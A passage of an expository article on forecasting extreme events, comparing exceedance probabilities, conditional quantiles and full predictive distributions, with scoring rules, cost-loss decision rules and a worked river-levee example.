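# Forecasting extreme events with thresholds, quantiles and full distributions

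## Four ways to forecast a rare, large outcome

A forecast of an extreme event states how likely some quantity is to turn out unusually large. The quantity may be the height of a river, the speed of a gust, the load on a power grid or the loss on a bank's trading book. Forecasters can give the probability that the outcome will exceed a fixed level, or the level that it will exceed with a fixed probability. They can also give several such probabilities or levels, or a full probability distribution from which users can work out what they need. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that forecasts in general should be full distributions. These take the most work, because the forecaster has to describe every possible outcome, including many that no user cares about. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the data and the decision.

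### One river and its distribution

Suppose a town lies behind a levee 5.0 m high. A forecaster uses today's rainfall and the gauges upstream to describe tomorrow's peak river level as Gaussian (a bell curve), with a mean of 3.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.7 m. Real river levels tend to be skewed, with a longer tail on the high side, but this example uses a Gaussian because the arithmetic is easy to check.

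This bell curve is a conditional distribution: it describes tomorrow's level given what the forecaster knows today, and it will look different the day after. Write Y for tomorrow's level and X for today's information. The cumulative distribution function

F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | X)

takes a river level y and returns the chance that the river stays at or below it. The chance of going above y is 1 − F(y). The quantile function Q runs the other way. It takes a probability τ, the quantile level, and returns the river level that the water will stay below with that probability. For a smooth distribution like this one the two functions are exact inverses, so F(Q(τ)) = τ. Rainfall is more awkward because many days have none at all. If tomorrow has a 70% chance of staying dry, every quantile up to level 0.7 is zero millimetres, and statisticians settle the matter by taking Q(τ) to be the smallest value y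 at which F(y) reaches τ.

### The four formats

The simplest format is one exceedance probability. The forecaster picks a hazard threshold, the fixed level above which the event counts as having happened, and gives the chance of exceeding it. Here the threshold is the levee top at 5.0 m, which is 1.5 m, or 2.14 standard deviations, above the mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds that level 1.6% of the time, so the forecast is "1.6% above 5.0 m".

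Forecasters can estimate the probability that an outcome will exceed a threshold in several ways. A threshold model, or binary classifier, learns only from a record of whether the outcome passed the threshold on each past day. Weather services often run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs that exceed the threshold. In *Exceedance Probability Forecasting via Regression*, Cerqueira and Torgo (2022) forecast a single wave height off Halifax, Canada, placed a Weibull distribution (a skewed curve that suits wave data) around it, and calculated the probability of exceeding the critical height as one minus the cumulative distribution function at that height. They point out that a classifier's threshold is fixed after training, whereas their model can give a probability for any height.

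The second format is a single conditional quantile. The forecaster fixes a probability and reports the corresponding river level. At quantile level 0.99, the Gaussian quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 3.5 + 2.33 × 0.7 = 5.13 m. The river will stay below this level with 99% probability. Because the forecast is in metres, an engineer can compare it directly with the height of a wall.

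A forecaster can also issue a set of quantiles or a set of exceedance probabilities. The 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles of tomorrow's river level are 3.50, 4.40, 4.65 and 5.13 m. The probabilities of exceeding 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 m are 24%, 7.7%, 1.6% and 0.2%. Both lists give points on the same curve, spaced by probability in the first and by height in the second, but the methods behind them differ more. Quantile regression trains a model to predict chosen quantiles directly from the measured levels by minimising an asymmetric absolute error called the pinball loss. Distribution regression, as the term is used here, fits a threshold model at each of many cutoffs to trace out the conditional distribution.

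The full predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible range of the outcome. Users can derive the other formats from it and also answer questions that those formats leave open. From the Gaussian, a user can calculate that the river has a 6% chance of peaking between 4.5 and 5.0 m, and that if it does top the levee, it will do so by 25 cm on average. A second river with a mean of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.4 m has the same 1.6% chance of passing 5.0 m, but would exceed it by 50 cm on average. A threshold forecast would be the same for both rivers, even though the difference matters to someone deciding how many sandbags to fill.

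### Two things called a "99th percentile"

People who work with extremes often speak of a "99th percentile cutoff", and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

A climatological quantile comes from the long-run record and is the same every day. Suppose that over many years the river has stayed below 4.2 m on 99% of days. Then 4.2 m is the climatological quantile at level 0.99, and "the river passes 4.2 m" is an event with a base rate, or long-run frequency, of 1%, which is three or four days a year. Tomorrow's chance is higher, at 16%, because the forecast mean is 3.5 m and 4.2 m is only one standard deviation above it.

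The other is the conditional quantile from the previous section, 5.13 m for tomorrow. It changes with the forecast, and if the forecast is right, the river has a 1% chance of exceeding it every day, wet or dry. The table compares tomorrow with two quieter days on which the standard deviation is also 0.7 m.

| Forecast mean | Chance of passing 4.2 m | Conditional 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.08% | 3.63 m |
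| 2.8 m | 2.3% | 4.43 m |
| 3.5 m (tomorrow) | 16% | 5.13 m |

A climatological quantile defines an event that must still be forecast, whereas a conditional quantile is itself a forecast. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, use separate notation for the two and show how they are related. The conditional chance of exceeding a climatological quantile varies from day to day, but its average over all days equals the base rate. In their Gaussian model, the chance varies more when the outcome is more predictable. It stays near the 1% base rate if today's information barely helps predict tomorrow's outcome, but if that information nearly determines the outcome, the chance is close to zero on most days and close to one on the rest.

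Both kinds of quantile are in everyday use. Flood engineers work with return periods, and the "100-year flood" is the level that a river has a 1% chance of passing in any given year. It is a climatological quantile of yearly maxima rather than daily levels, so it lies far above the river's 4.2 m. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency uses this flood to draw the high-risk zones on its flood insurance maps. Banks report value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is the loss that the bank expects to exceed on one trading day in a hundred. A bank that recomputes it from current market volatility is issuing a conditional quantile. International banking rules still require banks to check these figures against the losses that follow. Cerqueira and Torgo describe a threshold model for finance, built on logistic regression, that predicts whether the return on an asset will pass a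 set level.

Weather services combine these formats. For snow and freezing rain, the US Weather Prediction Center fits a distribution at each grid point and uses it to publish two kinds of map. One shows the chance of exceeding an amount, such as 6 inches of snow, and the other shows the amount at a chosen percentile. In explaining its forecasts to the public, the National Weather Service describes a "high end" value that the weather will stay below 90% of the time, which is a conditional quantile at level 0.9.

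American storm forecasts also changed recently because a probability alone does not show how severe an event might be. The Storm Prediction Center issues the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of a point, with separate figures for tornadoes, wind and hail on the first two days of the outlook. As with the two rivers, a small chance of a violent tornado and a small chance of a weak one could look much alike on such a map. In March 2026 the center added "conditional intensity" groups, which indicate how severe the hazard is likely to be if it occurs. The National Weather Service cites days with low probability but high intensity as one reason for the change.

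### Scoring warnings

To act on a probability, a user needs an alarm probability, the exceedance probability above which a warning goes out. Each day then falls into one of four groups. A hit is a warning followed by the event, a false alarm is a warning with no event, a miss is an event with no warning, and a correct negative is a day with neither.

*Forecast verification*, an online guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts as an example. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 82 of them. It also rained on 23 of the 245 days forecast to be dry. The hit rate is the share of rainy days that the forecaster predicted, 82 out of 105, or 0.78. The false-alarm rate is the share of dry days on which the forecaster predicted rain, 38 out of 260, or 0.15. The Peirce skill score is the hit rate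 minus the false-alarm rate, 0.63. It equals 1 for perfect warnings and 0 for a forecaster who always warns, never warns or warns at random.

The false-alarm ratio divides false alarms by warnings, whereas the false-alarm rate divides them by non-events. In the rain example, the ratio is 38 out of 120, or 0.32. Specialists sometimes confuse the two. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), a correction notice in *Weather and Forecasting*, reports a survey of 26 articles that used the terms, 10 of which used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

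For rare events the gap between the two becomes very large. Suppose an event happens on 100 days out of 10,000, a base rate of 1%, and a warning system has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Its Peirce score is a respectable 0.75. But it produces 80 hits and 495 false alarms (5% of the 9,900 quiet days), so 86% of its warnings are false. Baggio and Muzy favour the Peirce score for rare events because it does not explicitly depend on the base rate, which makes it easier to compare across thresholds. JWGFVR caution that for rare events it gives too much weight to the hit rate. The two views are compatible, because the score measures how well warnings separate event days from quiet days but is a poor guide to how often residents will evacuate unnecessarily.

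The Peirce score also favours a very low alarm probability. Adding a warning on a day with exceedance probability q raises the expected hit rate in proportion to q/p, where p is the base rate, and the expected false-alarm rate in proportion to (1 − q)/(1 − p). The first increase is larger whenever q is above p, so if the probabilities are right, the score is highest when the alarm probability equals the base rate. For the 4.2 m event, that means warning whenever the probability exceeds 1%. Plain accuracy, the share of days on which the forecaster was right, errs in the opposite direction, because a forecaster who never warns is right on 99% of days.

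### Scoring probabilities

Even before they are used to raise an alarm, probability forecasts can differ in calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of all the days given a 10% chance, about one in ten should bring the event. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities on days when the event is coming than on days when it is not. If the level passes 4.2 m on 1% of days, someone who forecasts a 1% chance every day has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Someone who ranks the days flawlessly but always states a tenth of the right probability has poor calibration, which is easier to fix than poor discrimination.

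The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm probability moves from high to low. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen event day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen quiet day. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that any transformation that keeps the forecasts in the same order does not change the curve, so the curve cannot reveal poor calibration. For example, dividing every probability by ten would not change the area, but a siren set to sound above 10% would never sound.

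Scores that take in both qualities compare each stated probability x with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common are penalties, so lower is better:

Brier score = (x − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln x if the event happens, −ln(1 − x) if it does not

Forecasters average these scores over many days. The 1.6% levee forecast earns a Brier score of 0.0003 if the river stays in and 0.97 if it floods. If the forecast had been 0.1% and the river had flooded, the Brier score would have been 1.00, which is hardly any worse. The logarithmic scores for the two forecasts differ much more, at 4.1 and 6.9 if the river floods, and the penalty is infinite if the forecast is exactly zero and the event happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's had a better Brier score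 than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite logarithmic score. Which score is preferable for rare events is partly a matter of taste. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat small differences between small probabilities as so grave, but people who insure against floods might well disagree.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports x, the expected penalty is

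p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x = p. Since no other report does as well, the rule is strictly proper. The absolute error |x − y| looks just as reasonable and fails the test. Its expected value is p + x(1 − 2p), so for any event with a probability below one half the best report is zero. A flood forecaster whose pay depended on absolute error would do well never to mention floods. Whole predictive distributions have proper scores of their own, among them the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

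The average Brier score also splits into parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for the uncertainty of the event itself. This last term is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and it is also the score of someone who forecasts the base rate every day. For a 1% event it is 0.0099. Nearly any sensible forecast of a rare event therefore has a tiny Brier score, and the raw number impresses more than it should. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

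Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / p(1 − p)

The Brier skill score is 0 for the base-rate forecast, 1 for a perfect forecast and negative for any forecast worse than the base rate. For an event with a 1% base rate, a Brier score of 0.0080 gives a skill score of 0.19.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which divide by a reference score, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier skill score the benefit of dishonest reporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Taking p from a long earlier record instead of the days under test removes the problem, because the divisor is then a constant. Small samples are harder to deal with. A year of daily forecasts contains only three or four days above 4.2 m, and giving one of them a 2% chance instead of 90% lowers the skill score for the whole year by about 0.26.

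## One alarm rule, written as a probability or as a quantile

An alarm probability equal to the base rate gives the best Peirce score, but it does not depend on what floods and precautions cost a particular user. Those costs lead to a simple rule for when to act. Applying the rule with an exceedance probability or with a conditional quantile gives the same answer.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a user can pay C for protection against an event that would otherwise cost L. If the chance of the event is q, acting costs C whatever happens, while waiting costs qL on average. Acting is cheaper when

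C < qL, or q > C/L.

The best alarm probability is therefore C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In *Predictability and economic value*, a lecture for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson traces this model to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings.

On the day when the river has a 1.6% chance of topping the 5.0 m levee, two users behind it must decide whether to move their property. A museum can carry its ground-floor collection upstairs for €10,000 and would lose €1 million if the collection got wet, a ratio of 1%. Waiting would cost the museum €16,000 on average, so it should move the collection. A car dealer can drive its stock to higher ground for €4,000 and would lose €200,000 if the cars flooded, a ratio of 2%. Waiting would cost the dealer €3,200 on average, so it should leave the cars where they are.

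Ratios in practice also tend to be small. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Each of these users should act when the event's probability exceeds their ratio, even if the event will probably not happen.

The rule assumes, among other things, that protection prevents the entire loss. Richardson shows that when it does not, L should include only the part of the loss that protection would prevent. If half of the museum's collection, by value, is too heavy to move, the preventable loss falls to €500,000 and the ratio rises to 2%. A 1.6% chance of flooding is below that ratio, so the museum should leave everything in place.

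The rule also assumes that the user is risk-neutral, caring only about the average cost over many occasions. A museum that could not survive a single flood would sensibly act at a lower probability. The rule further assumes a single yes-or-no action, but many users can take cheap steps early and expensive ones later.

The probability must also be calibrated. If the river tops the levee on 3% of the days with a 1.6% forecast, the dealer should move the cars on those days. Richardson suggests relabeling the probabilities using past results, so that users can act on the forecast as given.

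### The same rule in metres

Write t for the hazard threshold and p for the alarm probability. The exceedance probability of t is above p exactly when the conditional quantile at level 1 − p is above t. The proof is a chain of equivalent statements:

P(Y > t | X) > p

1 − F(t) > p

F(t) < 1 − p

t < Q(1 − p)

The last step holds because Q(1 − p) is the smallest level at which F reaches 1 − p, so F(t) is below 1 − p exactly when t is below that level. This holds even for rainfall, where F jumps at zero. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) gives the example of a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% who wants to stay dry. This user should take precautions whenever the 90% quantile of rainfall is above zero.

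In the river example, the dealer's ratio of 2% corresponds to the 0.98 quantile, which is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, at 4.94 m. This is below the levee top, so the dealer does nothing. The museum's ratio of 1% corresponds to the 0.99 quantile, which is 5.13 m and above the levee top, so the museum acts. Both decisions match the ones based on the 1.6% probability.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes the rule as a bet. Someone who can stake €1 to collect €50 if the river passes 5.0 m should bet only if the 98% quantile is above 5.0 m. The dealer on the other side of the bet faces the same odds.

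The quantile level depends on the user's alarm probability, not on how rare the event is. Velthoen (2016), in *Non-parametric extreme quantile estimation for the common shaped tail model*, writes an alarm for extreme rain both as a probability and as a quantile, and cites the code orange alert of the Dutch weather service, KNMI, which has an alarm probability of 60%. In quantile form, the service would issue the alert when the 0.4 quantile, which is below the median, exceeds the hazard threshold. A forecaster who warns only when extreme rain is more likely than not therefore doesn't need an extreme conditional quantile, even though the threshold may be an extreme climatological quantile.

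The two forms of the rule are equivalent when the probability and the quantile come from the same distribution. A threshold model and a quantile regression trained separately on the same record can still lead to different alarm decisions for a particular day, because each has its own estimation error.

### Which users one number can serve

The next table applies the rule to the forecast of tomorrow's river level for three hazard thresholds and three cost-loss ratios. The 4.5 m column might apply to a campsite on the low bank, and the 5.5 m column to a substation on raised ground.

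| | Above 4.5 m (7.7% chance) | Above 5.0 m (1.6% chance) | Above 5.5 m (0.2% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/L 1% (99% quantile 5.13 m) | act | act | wait |
| C/L 2% (98% quantile 4.94 m) | act | wait | wait |
| C/L 10% (90% quantile 4.40 m) | wait | wait | wait |

One exceedance probability is enough to fill in a whole column, because everyone who floods at 5.0 m can compare 1.6% with their own ratio, which the forecaster does not need to know. The forecaster can fill in a whole row by giving one conditional quantile instead. Everyone with a ratio of 1% can then compare 5.13 m with the height of their own floor, and the forecaster does not need to know those heights.

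Neither number is enough to work out the rest of the table. The campsite owner can tell from the 1.6% figure only that the chance of passing 4.5 m is at least 1.6%. The dealer can tell from the 99% quantile only that the chance of passing 5.0 m is more than 1%, not whether it is more than 2%.

When both thresholds and ratios differ between users, the forecaster has to issue several numbers or a distribution. Several quantiles can be enough for many users. Tomorrow's 95% and 99% quantiles are 4.65 and 5.13 m, so the chance of passing 5.0 m is between 1% and 5%. Users behind the levee with a ratio of 1% or less should act, and those with a ratio of 5% or more should wait. The dealer's ratio is between 1% and 5%, so the dealer would need to interpolate or ask for another quantile.

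A yes-or-no forecast is the most restrictive kind because the forecaster has already chosen both the threshold and the alarm probability. In *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration compared a single detailed simulation with an ensemble, or set, of 14 coarser ones that together used about as much computing power. Users of the single run had to act whenever it predicted the event, while users of the ensemble could choose how many runs had to agree before they acted. At 24 hours ahead, the single run was better only for users whose potential loss was roughly two to five times the cost of acting. From 72 hours onward, the ensemble was better for all users.

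American storm surge forecasts are given both as probabilities and as quantiles. The P-Surge system simulates a hurricane many times with different tracks, sizes and intensities, and weights each simulation. In a worked example by NOAA (2018), the simulations with more than 4 feet of surge carry 60% of the weight. Forecasters can report this as a 60% chance of more than 4 feet or as an "exceedance height" of 4 feet at 60%, which is the conditional quantile at level 0.4. The menu of NOAA's *Probabilistic NAEFS Based Operational Guidance* lists heights at six exceedance probabilities from 10% to 90%, and the chances of exceeding 1 foot, 2 feet and so on.

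The Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map, which is meant for communities, is less flexible. It always uses the 10% exceedance level, according to UCAR, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research. That is the right level for someone with a cost-loss ratio of 10%, whatever the height of their house. If the map shows no flooding at the address of a hospital with a ratio of 2%, the hospital learns only that its chance of flooding is no more than 10%, and it should look up the probability.

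One number can also serve users with different thresholds and different cost-loss ratios if the two vary together. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) evaluates the "crossing-point forecast", which suits users whose cost-loss ratio falls in proportion to the base rate of the event they fear. If the ratio equals the base rate, a user should act whenever today's chance of passing the threshold is higher than the long-run chance. The crossing point is the level at which the two chances are equal. Real users may not fit this pattern, since the base rate of an event doesn't determine what it costs a museum to move a painting.

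### When the quantile is the action

Many decisions are about how much to do. Suppose the town can top its levee with a temporary barrier and has to choose the height b of the finished top. Each metre that turns out to be unnecessary wastes an amount e, the excess cost. Each metre by which the barrier falls short costs s, the shortage cost. The expected cost is

G(b) = e · E[(b − Y)⁺] + s · E[(Y − b)⁺],

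where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Now raise the barrier by a sliver. The sliver is wasted if the river stays at or below b, which has probability F(b), and useful if the river goes higher, which has probability 1 − F(b). The slope of the expected cost is therefore

G′(b) = e · F(b) − s · (1 − F(b)).

The slope is negative for a low barrier and positive for a high one, and it is zero at the cheapest height, where

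F(b) = s / (s + e), or b = Q(s / (s + e)).

The best height is a conditional quantile whose level depends only on the two costs. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to stock. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) scales the costs of ordering too little and too much to q and 1 − q, so the best order is the quantile of demand at level q. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) notes that if the seller also knows the weather or the day of the week, the best order is a quantile of demand given that information. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) treats learning such orders from past sales data as a form of quantile regression.

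To connect this to the cost-loss rule, let each metre of barrier cost C and each metre of water above the top do damage L. An unnecessary metre wastes C. A missing metre does damage L but saves C, so the shortage cost is L − C. The quantile level is then (L − C)/L, or 1 − C/L, as before. If a metre of barrier costs €10,000 and a metre of overflow does €1 million of damage, the level is 0.99 and the top should be at 5.13 m, so the town should add 13 cm to its levee. If the barrier cost twice as much, the best height would be 4.94 m, which is lower than the existing levee, so the town should add nothing.

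In effect, the town is applying the yes-or-no rule to each centimetre in turn. It keeps building as long as the chance of the water rising above the current top is greater than C/L. Ehm and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take any forecast x and outcome y. The thresholds between x and y are the ones at which a user who trusted the forecast made the wrong choice. If the river came in higher than forecast, the user failed to protect against each of these levels, and if it came in lower, the user protected against them for nothing. Adding up the costs of these mistakes gives

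τ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x,

which is the pinball loss at quantile level τ. With τ = 1 − C/L, it equals the town's cost of building to the wrong height, divided by L. A forecaster who minimises the pinball loss is therefore minimising a user's costs, provided the user has that cost-loss ratio at every height.

The best quantile level can also be low. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues mention solar energy producers who must agree in advance how much they will deliver. Any extra output sells at a reduced price, while a shortfall brings a heavy penalty. If each unit of shortfall costs the producer four times as much as each unit of surplus, the producer should promise the quantile at level 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

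*Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that quantiles remain optimal for a wider class of costs than those linear in metres. For the barrier, both C and L can change with height, as long as their ratio stays the same. For example, the upper courses of a levee can be harder to build and protect more valuable property, if C and L rise in proportion. The result does not apply to a levee that collapses once water runs over it, because the first centimetre of overflow then causes most of the damage.

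The rule also fails when there is a fixed cost. In the example, the 13 cm of barrier costs about €1,280 and prevents about €1,650 of damage on average, a gain of roughly €360. If calling out the crew costs €500, the town should not put up the barrier. To calculate the gain, the town needs the exceedance probability at every height between 5.00 and 5.13 m, which the 99% quantile alone does not provide.

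### What a forecast is worth to one user

A forecast is worth something to a user if it lowers their costs. Forecasters often express this as a share of the largest possible saving:

value = (cost without forecast − cost with forecast) / (cost without forecast − cost with perfect forecast)

A user without a forecast knows only the base rate, and either always acts or never acts, whichever is cheaper. A value of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore it.

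Richardson shows that a given set of warnings is most valuable to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and that its value to them equals the Peirce score. With a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the warning system discussed earlier has a value of 0.75 for a user with a ratio of 1% but only 0.25 for a user with a ratio of 10%. The value is negative for ratios above 14%, because only 14% of the warnings are followed by the event. The Peirce score therefore overstates the value for every user whose ratio differs from the base rate.

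The same pattern appears in recent forecasts. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) examines when electric utilities should send out repair crews before storms. Forecast value peaks at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the outages, and falls from 0.377 with one day's notice to 0.302 with five. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single forecast with an ensemble one day ahead. For unusually warm weather, the single forecast has value for ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the models provided little or no value for rain and wind when the ratio was below 0.01. Users this cautious have to act on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate.

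An average score depends on an assumption about who the users are. The Brier skill score equals the overall value for a population whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Richardson's example is forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of 2%. Their Brier skill score was 0.06, but their value for the users who benefited most was around 0.6. Most of that hypothetical population has ratios far above 2% and gains almost nothing, while the orchard owners on Richardson's list would gain a great deal.

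All these results are for a fixed event and varying users. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues instead fix the user's cost-loss ratio, and with it the quantile level, and vary the hazard threshold, an approach that suits quantile forecasts. The user acts if the quantile is above the threshold, so each threshold gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting one rate against the other for all thresholds produces the relative user characteristic (RUC) curve, the counterpart of the ROC curve. The area under it measures how well the quantile forecast discriminates for that user. A second graph, the quantile value plot, shows the forecast's value to the same user at each threshold.

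They first tried these tools on artificial data, in which the outcome was Gaussian around a known signal with a standard deviation of 1. One forecast was perfect, one was always 0.75 too low, one had a third of the correct spread, and one had its mean shifted at random by up to 5 in either direction. The first three had the same area under the RUC curve, because a user could correct the errors in the second and third by acting at a different level. The randomly shifted forecast had a smaller area. Like the ROC curve, the RUC curve does not reveal miscalibration. The curves for the good and bad forecasts also nearly met at thresholds with very low or very high base rates, so the area is a weak guide to performance on extremes.

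The value plot can show miscalibration by including two curves. "Actual" value is what users get by using the quantile as issued, and "potential" value is what they could get by first correcting it against past results. The two are equal when the forecast is calibrated.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues then tested solar radiation forecasts from COSMO-DE-EPS, a 20-member ensemble run by the German Weather Service. They compared forecasts for 5 to 15 hours ahead with measurements at 32 German stations in the winter of 2012–13 and the summer of 2013. The area under the RUC curve was above 0.80 at every quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9. In winter, discrimination was better at high and low levels than in the middle. In summer it was roughly constant, declining slightly at high levels. The value plots showed gaps between potential and actual value, so users would have gained from recalibrating the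 forecasts. The results are encouraging for a solar producer, but the levels stop at 0.9, well short of the 0.98 and 0.99 that the dealer and the museum need.

Adding up the value to one user over all thresholds, with the same cost-loss ratio throughout, gives the quantile skill score. This is one minus the ratio of the forecast's average pinball loss to that of the climatological quantile. The score summarizes value for a user who, like the town with its barrier, has something at stake at every level. For a user with a single floor to keep dry, the value plot at that height is more relevant.

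*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) shows how much this matters in practice by comparing a European physics-based ensemble with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, on forecasts for 2021. The two had similar CRPS results for temperatures 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig simulated growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, with damage that set in gradually over a 3°C range. Using the AI model lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for sensitive ones. For simulated offshore wind farms choosing how much power to promise, the two models led to nearly equal costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because such a decision depends on the whole range of outcomes, much as the CRPS does. The cost functions were plausible but invented, so the percentages are only illustrative.

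## What is lost by cutting the outcome at one threshold

A threshold model reduces each day's river level to a yes or a no. Users cannot learn from its forecast how far above the threshold the river may rise. Training also loses information, because a day when the water stopped 5 cm below the top of the levee gets the same label as a day in a drought.

### How far above the threshold

The Gaussian forecast gave the river a 1.6% chance of topping the 5.0 m levee. Another forecast could give the same 1.6% chance but have any excess over the levee follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 m. The chance of passing 6.0 m would then be 1.6% × e⁻², or 0.22%, compared with 0.018% under the Gaussian forecast. It is higher because an exponential tail shrinks by the same factor with every extra metre, while a Gaussian tail shrinks faster the further out it goes.

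| | Gaussian tail | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing 5.0 m | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Chance of passing 5.5 m | 0.21% | 0.59% |
| Chance of passing 6.0 m | 0.018% | 0.22% |
| Conditional 99.9% quantile | 5.66 m | 6.39 m |

A threshold model for 5.0 m would give the same forecast whether the tail is exponential or Gaussian. That forecast is enough for a car dealer whose stock is a write-off as soon as any water gets in, but not for a telephone exchange with its equipment at 6.0 m and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1%. The exchange's operator should act if the tail is exponential and wait if it is Gaussian. A second threshold model at 6.0 m could in principle provide the forecast the operator needs, but it would have far fewer events to learn from. Even with the heavier exponential tail, the river passes 6.0 m only about a seventh as often as 5.0 m.

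### What yes-or-no labels leave out

The loss in training is easiest to measure on a river that nobody can predict. Suppose the daily level is Gaussian with the same mean every day and a known standard deviation, and a forecaster wants the probability p of passing a threshold z standard deviations above the mean. One method is to count the events in N days and divide by N. Another is to average the N measured levels, which gives an estimate of the mean, and read the probability off the bell curve. The variances of the two estimates are

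counting events: p(1 − p)/N

using the levels: φ(z)²/N

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. It appears in the second formula because an error in the mean of one hundredth of a standard deviation shifts the probability by about φ(z) hundredths.

With 1,000 days and a true probability of 1%, the forecaster who counts events will see about ten, and their estimate of the probability will typically be off by 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the forecaster who uses the levels. The next table gives the ratio of the two estimates' variances for other probabilities.

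| Event probability | Variance using levels ÷ variance counting events | Days of counting needed to match one day of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 0.072 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

For rare events φ(z) is close to zp, and z² is roughly 2 ln(1/p), so the ratio is roughly 2p ln(1/p), which falls almost in proportion to p. The ratio falls because counting depends on events that become scarcer as the threshold rises, while every measured level helps to estimate the mean.

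The advantage is smaller if the forecaster also has to estimate the standard deviation. The second variance then becomes φ(z)²(1 + z²/2)/N, and one day of levels gives as much information as just under 4 days of counting for a 1% event, instead of 14, and 15 days for a 0.1% event, instead of 88. Errors in the estimated standard deviation matter more the further the threshold is from the mean.

Medical statisticians have complained about the same practice for decades. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials, about two-thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than the ones with a numerical outcome, but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. This suggests that researchers underestimate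 how little information a yes-or-no outcome carries, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting a measurement in two, because some outcomes really are binary. Doctors often defend the practice on the grounds that treatment decisions are also yes-or-no. One reader of the post replied that a track coach has to decide who makes the team, but doesn't use a stopwatch that shows only "fast" and "slow" to do it.

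How much information is lost by cutting an outcome at a threshold depends on where the threshold is. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) examines maps of disease prevalence based on measurements that researchers have cut at a diagnostic threshold. In simulations and two applications, cutting the measurements lost substantial information for both estimation and spatial prediction, and the distance between the threshold and the mean was one of the factors that most affected the loss. This is a problem for forecasting extremes, because the thresholds are far from the mean by design.

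### When the mean can be predicted

A real forecaster has information about tomorrow, and the exceedance probability changes from day to day. Baggio and Muzy worked out what happens to the two methods in that case. Their model is

Y = μ(X) + noise.

Here μ(X) is the part of tomorrow's outcome that today's information determines, through a function the forecaster has to learn. The noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ. Over many days μ(X) also varies like a Gaussian, with standard deviation s, so the ratio σ²/s² measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The hazard threshold t is the climatological quantile that the outcome exceeds on a share p of all days. The exceedance probability on a given day is

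q = Φ((μ(X) − t)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With a mean of 3.5 m, a σ of 0.7 m and a threshold of 5.0 m, this is the familiar 1.6%.

The threshold model learns q directly from the labels by minimising the logarithmic score. The distribution model learns μ(X) from the measured outcomes by minimising the squared error, and then puts its estimate into the formula for q.

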